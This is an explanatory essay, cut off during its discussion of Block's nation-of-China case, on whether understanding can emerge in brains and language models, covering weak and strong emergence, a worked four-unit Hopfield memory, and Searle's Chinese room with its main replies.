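# Can understanding emerge from complex systems? Brains and language models compared

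## What it means to say that understanding emerges

A property is emergent when a whole has it, the parts lack it, and it arises from how those parts are organised. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, for example, though a single water molecule is neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. H. Lewes, the Victorian philosopher who coined the term "emergence", already applied it to mental properties that arise from neural processes.

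The idea now plays a part in disputes about language models, the artificial networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model consists of a very large number of units, each of which does a little arithmetic and passes on the result. No unit understands anything. It is tempting to conclude that the model as a whole cannot understand anything either, and a short argument from the human brain tells against that step. The emergence argument, as it may be called, runs as follows:

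1. A person who speaks English understands English.
2. No single neuron in that person's brain understands English.
3. The person's understanding arises from the neurons, their connections and their interactions.
4. Therefore a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands.
5. Therefore the fact that no unit of an artificial network understands English does not show that the network fails to understand it.

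John Searle imagined a gymnasium full of people passing signals to one another as neurons do, and denied that such a crowd would understand Chinese. In *Could a machine think?*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990) replied that each person's ignorance is irrelevant, because "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does".

The emergence argument shows that a system could understand even if none of its parts does. It does not show that a particular system, such as a given language model, does understand. Cogs, like neurons, don't understand English, but nobody would infer that a gearbox does. The Churchlands wrote that even if someone built a faithful copy of a brain with one person in place of each neuron, there would be no guarantee that its activity was real thought, since the theory of the brain behind the copy might be wrong. There was also no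 guarantee in advance that it was not real thought. The argument therefore removes one reason to deny that a system understands, but showing that it does understand requires evidence about how that system works and what it can do.

The premises are hard to reject, though people have tried. Some philosophers object that only the whole living person understands English, not the brain or its neurons. The argument still holds if they are right, because the person is also a whole whose parts do not understand English. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul can deny that understanding arises from neurons at all, but this view has had little influence on research into artificial intelligence. Searle (1990), by contrast, accepts that humans are biological machines that think, and that other materials might also support thought. He objects to the idea that running a program could be enough by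 itself.

The brain shows that a system can understand even when none of its parts do, but it does not prove that a network of computer units could, because neurons may do something relevant that units do not. The brain therefore supports only a negative conclusion about artificial networks, that the units' lack of understanding does not show that the whole network lacks it.

### What "understanding" covers

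In the most ordinary sense, understanding a language means knowing what its words and sentences mean. Ludwig Wittgenstein identified a word's meaning with its use in a language, and later philosophers concluded that someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. Others require more than correct use. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of the competing accounts, describes the view that a speaker's word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because a causal chain leads from the speaker, through other speakers, back to the man. If understanding a word requires such a chain, then whether a system understands depends on its history as well as its present abilities. Some philosophers think that language models have such a chain indirectly, through the people who wrote their training texts. Critics answer that the link must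 run through the senses and the body, or that a speaker must intend to communicate something.

Epistemologists, who study knowledge, tend to mean something different by understanding. A pupil who can explain why one battle led to the next understands a war, whereas one who has only memorised the date of every battle knows many facts about it. Jonathan Kvanvig describes this kind of understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information, and Stephen Grimm describes it as seeing how things hang together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from accounts of this kind to study language models. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and James Woodward proposed a natural test for it, which is whether someone can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

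Philosophers disagree about what the grasp consists in. On what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, it consists in what a system has inside it, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same case. For example, a future scanner might show that a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation even though the student keeps misapplying it. Many people would hesitate to say that this student understands the law, which favours the ability-based account. But any finite set of test results fits several different abilities, some broad and some narrow, which gives researchers a reason to look inside the system. The choice of account matters in practice for language models, because good test scores may be part of what understanding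 is on the ability-based account but are only indirect evidence of it on the model-based account.

Understanding is also associated with a feeling, the "click" when a proof or a joke suddenly makes sense. This feeling is a poor guide even in people, who often feel that they understand something and then fail to explain it. Chen and colleagues cite this mismatch as a difficulty for anyone who would base understanding on the feeling. Understanding might still need conscious experience of some other kind. Earlier philosophers tended to dismiss this idea, but some recent ones think that the conscious act of imagining may be essential. In their example, someone who has learned that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. It remains unsettled whether this gain is a deeper grasp of the same fact, which a system without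 consciousness might reach by another route, or a separate kind of understanding that such a system cannot have.

Understanding here means grasping meanings, or how facts fit together, and being able to use that grasp in new situations. Most of the dispute over language models concerns this sense of the word, which leaves open the role of consciousness. The question must also specify a system and what it is supposed to understand. Chen and colleagues recommend asking "Does S understand T?", and they note that S could be a whole class of networks, one trained network, a trained network with access to tools such as the internet, or a network together with the human who guides it. T could be English grammar, the meanings of words, or the mind of the person typing. A network might understand English syntax but not grief. Much of the heated disagreement comes from people answering different versions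 of the question.

### More is different

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) is the best-known statement of emergence among scientists. Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist, was annoyed by colleagues who thought that only the search for fundamental laws was fundamental science. He fully accepted reductionism, the thesis that the same basic laws govern all matter, including minds and bodies. But he rejected the "constructionist" thesis that people often assume along with it, that someone who knew the laws could start from them and rebuild the rest of the world. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and he argued that studying these properties requires new concepts and is as fundamental as any other research.

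One of his examples is the crystal. The laws of physics are the same at every point in space, but the atoms of a crystal form a regular grid, with atoms at some points and not at others. The crystal therefore has less symmetry than the laws that govern it. Another example is superconductivity, the ability of some cold materials to carry current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. Both phenomena follow the laws of physics. The new property belongs to many particles acting together, and a few particles could not have it, just as a handful of atoms cannot form a rigid solid.

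Anderson was more cautious about minds than those who quote him sometimes are. He warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity appears in simple physical systems and how it appears in biology and culture, beyond the general fact that taking a system apart is easier than building it up in thought. So we cannot learn much from the crystal about how understanding arises. But it does show, in a case far removed from the brain, that we cannot conclude a whole lacks a property just because its parts do.

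### Weak and strong emergence

Claims about "emergence" vary widely in strength. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) observe in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the term has no single accepted definition. The most important distinction for the emergence argument is between weak and strong emergence. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts and their interactions, although it may be hard to predict from them, whereas a strongly emergent property does not follow from them even in principle.

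*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the weak notion a precise definition. It applies to systems with many small parts and a rule for how the states of the parts change from moment to moment. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions (such as the starting state), "but only by simulation". This means one has to work through the changes step by step, with no short cut.

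Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It is played on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead. The only rules are that a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of them were. One pattern of five living cells, the "glider", travels diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps, although the cells themselves never move. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows into a sprawling, irregular shape and throws off gliders as it goes. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow for ever on an infinite grid except to let the game run. He insisted that this has nothing to do with human limitations, because even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation, though it would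 finish faster than we do.

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), a workshop text, David Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if the truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. He calls it strongly emergent if those truths can't be deduced from the low-level truths even in principle. He kept these definitions almost unchanged in a 2006 chapter. Chalmers defines weak emergence by what an observer would expect, whereas Bedau defines it by which derivations exist. Both consider gliders only weakly emergent, because everything about a glider follows from the rules and the starting position.

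Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. In his view, a person's brain state does determine their conscious state, but through additional laws of nature that physics does not contain. Bedau criticises a version of strong emergence that goes further than Chalmers's definition, in which the whole exerts causal powers over its parts that do not come from the parts. He grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", and he complains that its defenders keep citing the same few decades-old papers as scientific support. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, holds that weak emergence fits a purely physical picture of the world and that strong emergence does not, and she argues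 that free will is strongly emergent.

An argument from brains to computers requires only weak emergence. A computer's output follows step by step from its program, data and inputs. This holds even when the program makes random choices, since Bedau counts accidental events among the external conditions that a simulation takes in. If understanding in the brain is weakly emergent, it consists in what the neurons do together, with no extra ingredient, and another system whose parts did the relevant things together would also understand. What those relevant things are remains an open and largely empirical question. If some of them depend on the chemistry of living cells, units that only add and multiply might never do them.

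Even if understanding were strongly emergent, it would be a mistake to infer that a whole doesn't understand because its parts don't, since brains understand and individual neurons don't. Computers might still be able to understand. But some further law of nature would connect brains with understanding, and studying how a computer works, which is the ordinary way to investigate the question, could not by itself tell us whether that law applied to computers too.

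How serious this worry is depends on what "understanding" means. Chalmers's reasons for strong emergence concern what experience feels like. They don't show that the ability to use a word correctly, or to trace how one fact explains another, is more than weakly emergent, and he expects that the physical facts and the facts about consciousness would together determine everything else. Those who hold that understanding requires conscious experience, however, must face every difficulty about consciousness when they try to explain understanding.

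### A memory made of four units

A small network that one can work through by hand makes weak emergence less abstract. The building block of an artificial network is the unit, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a simple function of the sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers that arrive from other units, and each weight w sets how much one of those numbers raises or lowers the total. The constant b shifts the total up or down, and f is a fixed function. Churchland and Churchland described networks of such units as models of a central feature of the brain's fine structure, in which the pattern of connections determines how one pattern of activity turns into another.

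In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), the physicist John Hopfield showed that units of this type can jointly act as a memory. He asked whether large collections of simple neurons have useful collective properties, as large collections of atoms have magnetic ones. Every unit in his network can connect to every other. In the version used here, each unit has the value +1 or −1, b is zero, and f returns the sign of the sum. The units update one at a time, in random order.

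Suppose that the network is to store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). Hopfield's recipe sets the weight between units i and j to the product of their values in the pattern, w_ij = x_i x_j, and gives no unit a connection to itself. Two units with the same value in the pattern get a weight of +1, and two units with opposite values get −1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
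| **Unit 2** | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Unit 3** | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Unit 4** | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Now start the network from a damaged copy of the pattern, (+1, +1, +1, −1), in which unit 2 has the wrong value. When the turn of unit 2 comes, its input is

(−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3

The sum is negative, so unit 2 flips from +1 to −1, which restores the stored pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). The order of updating does not matter here, because the inputs to units 1, 3 and 4 in the damaged state are +1, +1 and −1, which match those units' current values. Once the pattern is restored, every unit's input is three times its own value, so no unit changes again.

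Hopfield explained why such a network settles down by defining a quantity that he called E, by analogy with the energy of a physical system. For states s₁ to s₄ it is

E = −(sum of w_ij s_i s_j over all pairs of units)

With four units there are six pairs. In the damaged state, the three pairs that include unit 2 contribute −1 each and the other three contribute +1 each, so E = 0. In the repaired state, all six contribute +1, so E = −6. When a unit changes its value, E changes by minus the product of that change and the unit's input, here −(−2)(−3) = −6. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so the product is positive and E falls. Because the network has a finite number of states and E falls with each flip, the flips must eventually stop. One can picture the state as a ball rolling downhill into the nearest valley, with the stored pattern at the bottom.

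The network as a whole stores the memory, but no single part does. A unit holds a single value, and a weight records only whether two units agree or disagree in the pattern. The weights do not distinguish the pattern from its mirror image, (−1, +1, −1, +1), which has the same agreements and disagreements and is just as stable. Of the 16 possible states, five lead to the stored pattern and five to its mirror image. The remaining six are halfway between the two, and which one they reach depends on which unit updates first.

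Larger networks behave similarly but make more mistakes. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with five stored patterns. From random starting states, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, roughly 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states that matched no stored pattern. When the starting state differed from the nearest stored pattern in five units or fewer, the network reached that pattern over 90% of the time. Errors become severe once the number of patterns exceeds about 0.15 times the number of units. Krakauer and colleagues list this kind of memory among widely recognised emergent phenomena.

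By Bedau's strict standard, the four-unit network is a borderline case at best, since a little algebra is enough to predict, without a simulation, where most states will go. In the later paper *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau contrasted weak emergence with "resultant" properties, which are easy to deduce from the parts. Being a circle is one such property. No point on the circle is round, but anyone who knows that all the points are equally far from a centre can deduce the shape at once. The small network is similar to the circle in this respect, while a large network with many overlapping patterns is more like the Game of Life. In both networks, though, the memory follows entirely from the units, the weights and the starting state.

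A Hopfield network's memory is emergent, but nobody would call it understanding. Hopfield's own example of what such a memory should do was to complete the reference to a 1941 physics paper by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier from the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)". A network that did so would have no grasp of what a paper is, who Wannier was or why anyone would cite him, and it could not use the reference for anything. An emergent property can therefore be useful and somewhat mind-like but still fall far short of understanding, so calling a capacity "emergent" does not show that it is understanding.

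### How a language model makes a prediction

A language model has vastly more units than Hopfield's networks did, arranged differently and used for a different task. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers. In some steps of each layer, units compute weighted sums and simple functions of them, as in the formula above. In others, known as attention, the model calculates from the text itself how much each earlier token should contribute to the numbers at the current position. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. If the text so far were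 "The best pet is a" and only "dog" and "cat" were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training. It compares the model's predictions with the actual next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training on human feedback and on tasks usually follows. Beckmann and Queloz stress that we can learn little from this training task about how a model performs it, whether by counting which words tend to follow which or by some more elaborate internal organisation.

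## The Chinese room and whether a whole can understand when its parts do not

A patient person with enough paper could do a language model's calculation by hand, looking up the numbers for each token, doing the sums and writing down the next token, without knowing what language the text was in. Searle (1980) imagined a similar case in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and used it to argue that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

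Searle's immediate target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle did not object to using programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called "weak AI". He objected to "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story and that the program explains how people understand it.

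Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another and for handing certain symbols back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and a set of questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands only the English ones.

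The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the core of the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle later put the point more generally. Programs work by syntax, handling symbols according to their form, whereas minds have semantics, or meanings. He holds that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, and he offers the room as support.

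Searle accepts that brains are machines that think, so he has no reason to reject the claim that a system could understand when none of its parts does. He grants that a brain runs any number of programs under some description, but he denies that this is why it understands. His argument goes wrong where he infers that the room doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man inside it doesn't.

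### The system and the man who memorises it

The most common objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component of a system, like the central processor of a computer, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. The system also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the notes on scrap paper. The emergence argument is similar, with a neuron in place of the man.

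Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, points out that Searle's argument is invalid whether or not the room understands anything, because it draws a conclusion about the system from a premise about the man. The fact that a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea doesn't show that the company hasn't. Copeland doesn't claim that the system understands Chinese, and he doubts that Schank's program understood anything.

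Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects to a later version of the example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but the clerk's organisation may have some. Damper says that the law sets up companies to own things on people's behalf, and that nothing comparable is true of the room. But a counterexample to a form of inference needs only a true premise and a false conclusion, so it doesn't have to resemble the room in other ways. Damper also complains that Copeland's point is hard to tell apart from a modest systems reply, on which the system merely *could* understand. That complaint is fair, and the modest reply is the only one that the emergence argument supports.

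Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and all the stored symbols, does every calculation in his head, and walks out of the room. Now "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him", but he still has no idea which symbol means hamburger. Searle concludes that if the man does not understand Chinese, the system can't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

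Searle first argued that because the man in the room does not understand Chinese, the system containing him does not either. Once the man has memorised everything, the system is part of him, so Searle now argues from the whole to the part. As Copeland points out, this assumes that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can. Searle gives no reason to believe this. To test the assumption, Copeland imagines researchers programming a small area of a man's cortex to prove theorems in a branch of logic, without harming his other faculties. The man watches the formulas on a screen, but they mean nothing to him. Part of him can prove theorems that he cannot. Searle could insist that the man *can* now prove them, even if he denies it. But then the memoriser could also be wrong when he says he understands no Chinese, and Searle's argument relies on his being right.

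The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who sides with Searle on this point, dismisses such stories as "heroics", and Damper calls this one wildly implausible. Their objection would count against someone who said that a memorised program really does understand Chinese, but it doesn't save Searle's assumption, which must hold in every possible case. A later example of Copeland's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be a more ordinary exception. In it, modules in our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though most people who can catch one could not solve those equations on paper. A sceptic can reply that the brain only behaves *as if* it solved them, but that is much the same dispute as the one about the room.

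Searle also has a reply that does not depend on the assumption about parts. Suppose the memoriser contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. According to Searle, the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This argument is stronger because it raises the question of what could connect the Chinese symbols with the things they are about. But Searle describes the Chinese subsystem as it seems to the memoriser, who might well be unaware of anything the subsystem did understand.

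The claim that the memoriser himself would understand nothing is less certain than it looks. Damper learned multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. Memorising a program for fluent Chinese is far beyond any human being, so Damper doubts that anyone can know what it would be like. He admits that the cases differ, because a teacher helps the child see what the tables are for, whereas Searle's man does not know that he is answering questions. This difference makes Searle's second premise plausible, but the premise rests on an intuition about a person unlike anyone who has ever lived.

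### A separate mind

Several scientists who commented on Searle's article in 1980, including Marvin Minsky, suggested that the running program might give rise to a mind of its own, distinct from the man's. Perhaps this mind would be the one that understands, rather than the man or the whole collection of man, book and paper. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, explains the idea with a toothache. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always produces the experience of a toothache, and a man runs the program by shuffling cards. If the claim were true, there would be a toothache, but the man would not feel it, because his experiences depend on his neurons and not on the pattern of the cards. Searle assumes that any understanding in the room would have to belong to the man. Maudlin sees no reason to accept this, even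 though his paper mainly argues that no computational theory of consciousness can work.

The philosopher David Cole argued that any mind behind the room's answers would not be Searle's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not give Searle's height or breakfast. His memories, beliefs and tastes play no part in producing it. Cole also imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and opinions, and the Chinese speaker denies knowing any Korean. The same mind cannot both know Korean and not know it, so if there are minds behind these answers, there are two.

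This argument depends on its "if" clause being true. A novelist can invent two characters with incompatible memories without bringing any extra people into existence. Cole's cases show that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nobody in the room understands it, but they do not show that somebody does.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out a procedure could produce a "disembodied" understanding that has no effect on their own consciousness. Another of Cole's thought experiments makes this reaction look less reliable. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of the chemicals it received and released. Together the neurons would produce someone who understood English, but they would find this hard to believe, particularly if they themselves thought only in Chinese. The man in the room is in a similar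 position. Margaret Boden, another philosopher, noted that he is a conscious agent, whereas a computer's processor is not. In Searle's story, we look at the whole system from the viewpoint of a component, but no component of a real computer has one.

### Who has to prove what

Searle objects that the systems reply "simply begs the question". He argues that the only reason to say something in the room understands Chinese is that the room gives the right answers by running a program, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. He adds that by this standard a stomach would also understand things, since it can be described as processing information.

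This is a good objection to the attribution claim, the claim that a particular system does understand. Anyone who says the room understands Chinese, or a given language model understands English, needs evidence about that system.

The objection has much less force against the claim that a system could understand although none of its parts does. Copeland and defenders of the modest systems reply take no position on whether the room actually understands, so they don't have to prove that it does. Searle, however, has to prove that *no* program is enough for understanding. For that he needs to show that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and his story shows at most that the man doesn't.

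Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, made a similar distinction, complaining that Searle ran together several claims, including that computers can or someday will think and that some already do. Searle could be right that people had no good grounds for saying Schank's program understood stories, even if some other program could.

### Emergence in another possible world

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, agrees with Searle that the usual systems replies beg the question, and he tries to construct one that does not. He first turns the story into an explicit argument. With his six premises about the room merged into one, it runs as follows:

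1. Someone who knows no Chinese could follow English rules for handling Chinese symbols and give answers as good as a fluent speaker's.
2. If that is possible, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.
3. Therefore syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

Searle stipulates what happens in the room, so Shaffer concentrates on premise 2, which needs support because it goes from one person's ignorance to a general claim about syntax. Shaffer thinks Searle must be assuming that if the person in the room lacks a native speaker's mental states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content. Searle calls it a "simple logical truth" that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, but this is what the argument was supposed to establish.

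To show that the assumption could be false, Shaffer describes a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be. It is much like ours, except that meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The person in the room still knows no Chinese, because her rules are not rich enough. If they were, she would understand it (or the room would, since Shaffer thinks his point works either way). Searle's story is therefore true in this world, even though syntax of the right kind is sufficient for meaning. Shaffer finds no contradiction in this. He says that emergent properties such as liquidity are common in our world, and that for all we know the world he describes is the actual one.

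The example is still partly in Searle's favor. The rules in Searle's story produce answers that nobody can tell from a native speaker's. If those rules are still too poor for understanding, perfectly fluent conversation does not guarantee understanding even in Shaffer's world. Something else must make a system of syntax rich enough for understanding, and Shaffer doesn't say what.

In *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, Nute (2011) replied that Shaffer had misread the premise. Shaffer takes Searle to be claiming that there is no possible world in which the story is true and the person in the room understands Chinese. But to say that one thing is not sufficient for another is only to say that the first can occur without the second. A single wet match that fails to light shows that striking a match is not sufficient for a flame, however many dry ones light. Similarly, Searle needs only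 one possible world that contains the syntax without the semantics, even if syntax gives rise to meaning in some other world.

The philosopher Shuyi Feng examined this exchange in detail. Feng (2020), in *On a Modal Version of the Chinese Room Argument*, thinks that Nute reads the premise correctly but has not shown that it is true. Let SY stand for "there is rich enough syntax" and SE for "there is meaning". The positions are then:

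| | Claim |
|---|---|
| What Searle needs | It is possible that SY is true and SE is false. |
| What would refute him | Necessarily, if SY is true, then SE is true. |
| What Shaffer's world has to show | It is *possible* that, necessarily, if SY is true, then SE is true. |

According to S5, a widely used logic of possibility and necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. Shaffer's world would therefore refute Searle if it were possible, but describing a world does not show that it is possible. Feng compares the case with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone who does not know whether the conjecture is true can suppose that it is, or that it isn't, without noticing a contradiction, yet one of those suppositions is impossible. Similarly, we could only show that syntax is *possibly* bound to produce meaning by proving that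 it *is* bound to, and with that proof Shaffer would not need his imaginary world. Feng concludes that neither philosopher has settled whether the premise is true.

Nute's reading still does not justify the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's. Searle's story guarantees only that the man lacks understanding. His argument needs a possible world where the syntax is present but nothing has the corresponding understanding, whether the man, the room or a separate mind that the program produces.

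On Nute's reading, Searle's premise could also be true without ruling out computers that understand. If understanding is weakly emergent from symbol manipulation, the same steps would produce it in every possible world, and Searle would be wrong. If it is strongly emergent, it also depends on a further law of nature. A world without that law could contain the same steps and no understanding, so Searle would be right that syntax is not sufficient by itself. But our world might have the law, and then a suitably programmed computer here would understand.

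### From a rule book to trained weights

Schank and his colleagues wrote their program's rules, whereas an automatic procedure sets a language model's weights. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) treats this difference as a detail. On this view, the room follows explicit rules and the network relies on learned weights and patterns of activation, but both manipulate symbols without understanding them. The comparison is fair to Searle, who said that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. A man who worked through a Chinese language model's arithmetic by hand would learn no more Chinese than the man with the rule book, but it would be just as wrong to infer from his ignorance that the model understands nothing.

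Copeland also defended artificial networks by arguing that someone who works through a network's calculations by hand is only simulating the network. Searle himself says that a simulated storm does not leave anyone wet, so a real network might understand even if a simulation of it did not. This argument does little to support the claim that today's language models understand, because they normally run on digital chips and their units exist only as steps in the chips' arithmetic, so there is no separate network for the computer to simulate.

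The contents of the rule book also matter. A Chinese speaker could ask the room for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there are infinitely many such questions, so no finite list of answers could cover them all. The rule book must therefore include a method of calculation. The paper criticises Searle's opponents for arguing about who in the room understands without defining understanding, and it proposes to measure how far a system generalises instead of memorising. For someone who thinks that understanding consists in what a system can do, such a measure would provide evidence for or against the attribution claim. It would not persuade Searle, who says that his adding machine understands exactly nothing, although it has a general method for addition.

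The newsletter Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further and declares the Chinese room argument dead. It argues that Searle's rule book connects symbols only with other symbols, whereas a language model develops a map of meanings. In the article's simplified example, each animal has one score for how deadly it is and another for how fast it is. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is therefore closer to the scorpion, at a distance of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, than to the tiger, at √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3. A real model uses thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings end up close together, so that "shoe" is nearer to "boot" than to "tree". The map isn't given to the model but forms as training corrects the model's errors.

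The map does not refute Searle by itself, because his argument already covered Schank's program, which contained a representation of what happens in restaurants. But the map is relevant to his complaint that people's only grounds for attributing understanding are a program with the right inputs and outputs. If researchers find that a model's internal organisation reflects what words mean, they have another kind of evidence. Nonzero defines understanding as the use of structures that work broadly like those human understanding depends on. It claims only that language models have some elements of understanding in this sense, and leaves open whether they experience understanding.

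A map of this kind may still relate words only to one another. Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains every Chinese word in Chinese. *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) describes a version by the linguist Emily Bender that is closer to how a language model learns. Someone who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, sits in a library full of Thai books. Bender argues that this person might pick up enough patterns to produce answers but would not really understand Thai, even with unlimited time. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, also argues that language models cannot tie their words to definite concepts. The three points on the animal map, for example, could equally well represent three vehicles scored for price and speed, with the same distances between them. A map with thousands of words and dimensions has far fewer natural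 interpretations, but people disagree about whether it has only one, and whether that would be enough for understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether language models understand.

Many models now process images as well as text. If you point a phone's camera at an apple, such a model can name the fruit and suggest desserts to make with it. According to Nonzero, this supplies the missing link between the word and the thing. Searle had already considered a robot whose computer received images from a camera in 1980. He answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man inside would not know they came from a camera. But the man's ignorance does not settle whether the whole system understands what an apple is.

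## Brains built from water pipes or people

The man in Searle's room does nothing that resembles what a brain does. A computer might have a better claim to understand Chinese if it copied the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. To test that idea, philosophers have imagined systems organised like a brain but made of water pipes or people with radios. Most readers find it absurd that such a system could understand or feel anything, but it is less clear whether their reaction is evidence that it couldn't.

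### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described the oldest of these cases in his *Monadology* (1714; passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He asked readers to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged until they could walk into it as they would a mill. He said they would find only "parts which work one upon another" and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts. He meant the argument to cover thought as well as feeling.

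Leibniz therefore rejects the idea that a person's understanding arises from neurons. Anyone who accepts that idea cannot use the mill against computers, because a visitor to an enlarged brain would see neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, but no understanding. Similarly, a visitor to the four-unit memory described earlier would see +1s and −1s but no memory. Leibniz could answer that we can explain the memory once we know the weights, whereas nobody has explained perception in this way. That is still roughly true of conscious experience, but the lack of an explanation so far does not show that none exists.

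### Dneprov's stadium

The Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote fiction as A. Dneprov, published the short story "The Game" in 1961. An English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (2018). In the story, a professor seats 1,400 young mathematicians on the grass of a stadium and gives them rules for handling binary numbers. The narrator cuts each number down to its first four digits and calls it out to the next person. The players don't know what the game is for. By the third hour the narrator has dealt with at least 70 numbers, so if the others were equally busy, the stadium has processed about 100,000.

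The next day the professor reveals that the participants have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. The result was "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator suspects that the student who left caused the error. The crowd had been imitating a Soviet computer called the Ural, with the Georgian delegation as its memory. The professor concludes that machines cannot think, because the people who made up this computer had no idea what they were doing.

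A student objects that nobody said a single neuron has thoughts, and that a thought is "the joint product of numerous neurons". The professor replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts". The student's objection is the emergence argument, which the Churchlands used against Searle almost 30 years later.

He gave up too easily, because the professor had only made the idea sound silly. But the professor has a good case against this particular machine, since a dictionary, some grammar rules and one translated sentence are poor evidence that anything understood Portuguese. The story is about thinking and understanding, and nobody in it asks whether the stadium felt anything.

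### The nation of China

Later versions are more often about feeling. In 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot run by office workers connected by telephone. The puzzle was whether the robot could be in pain. The best-known case, the nation of China, comes from Ned Block's 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism*.

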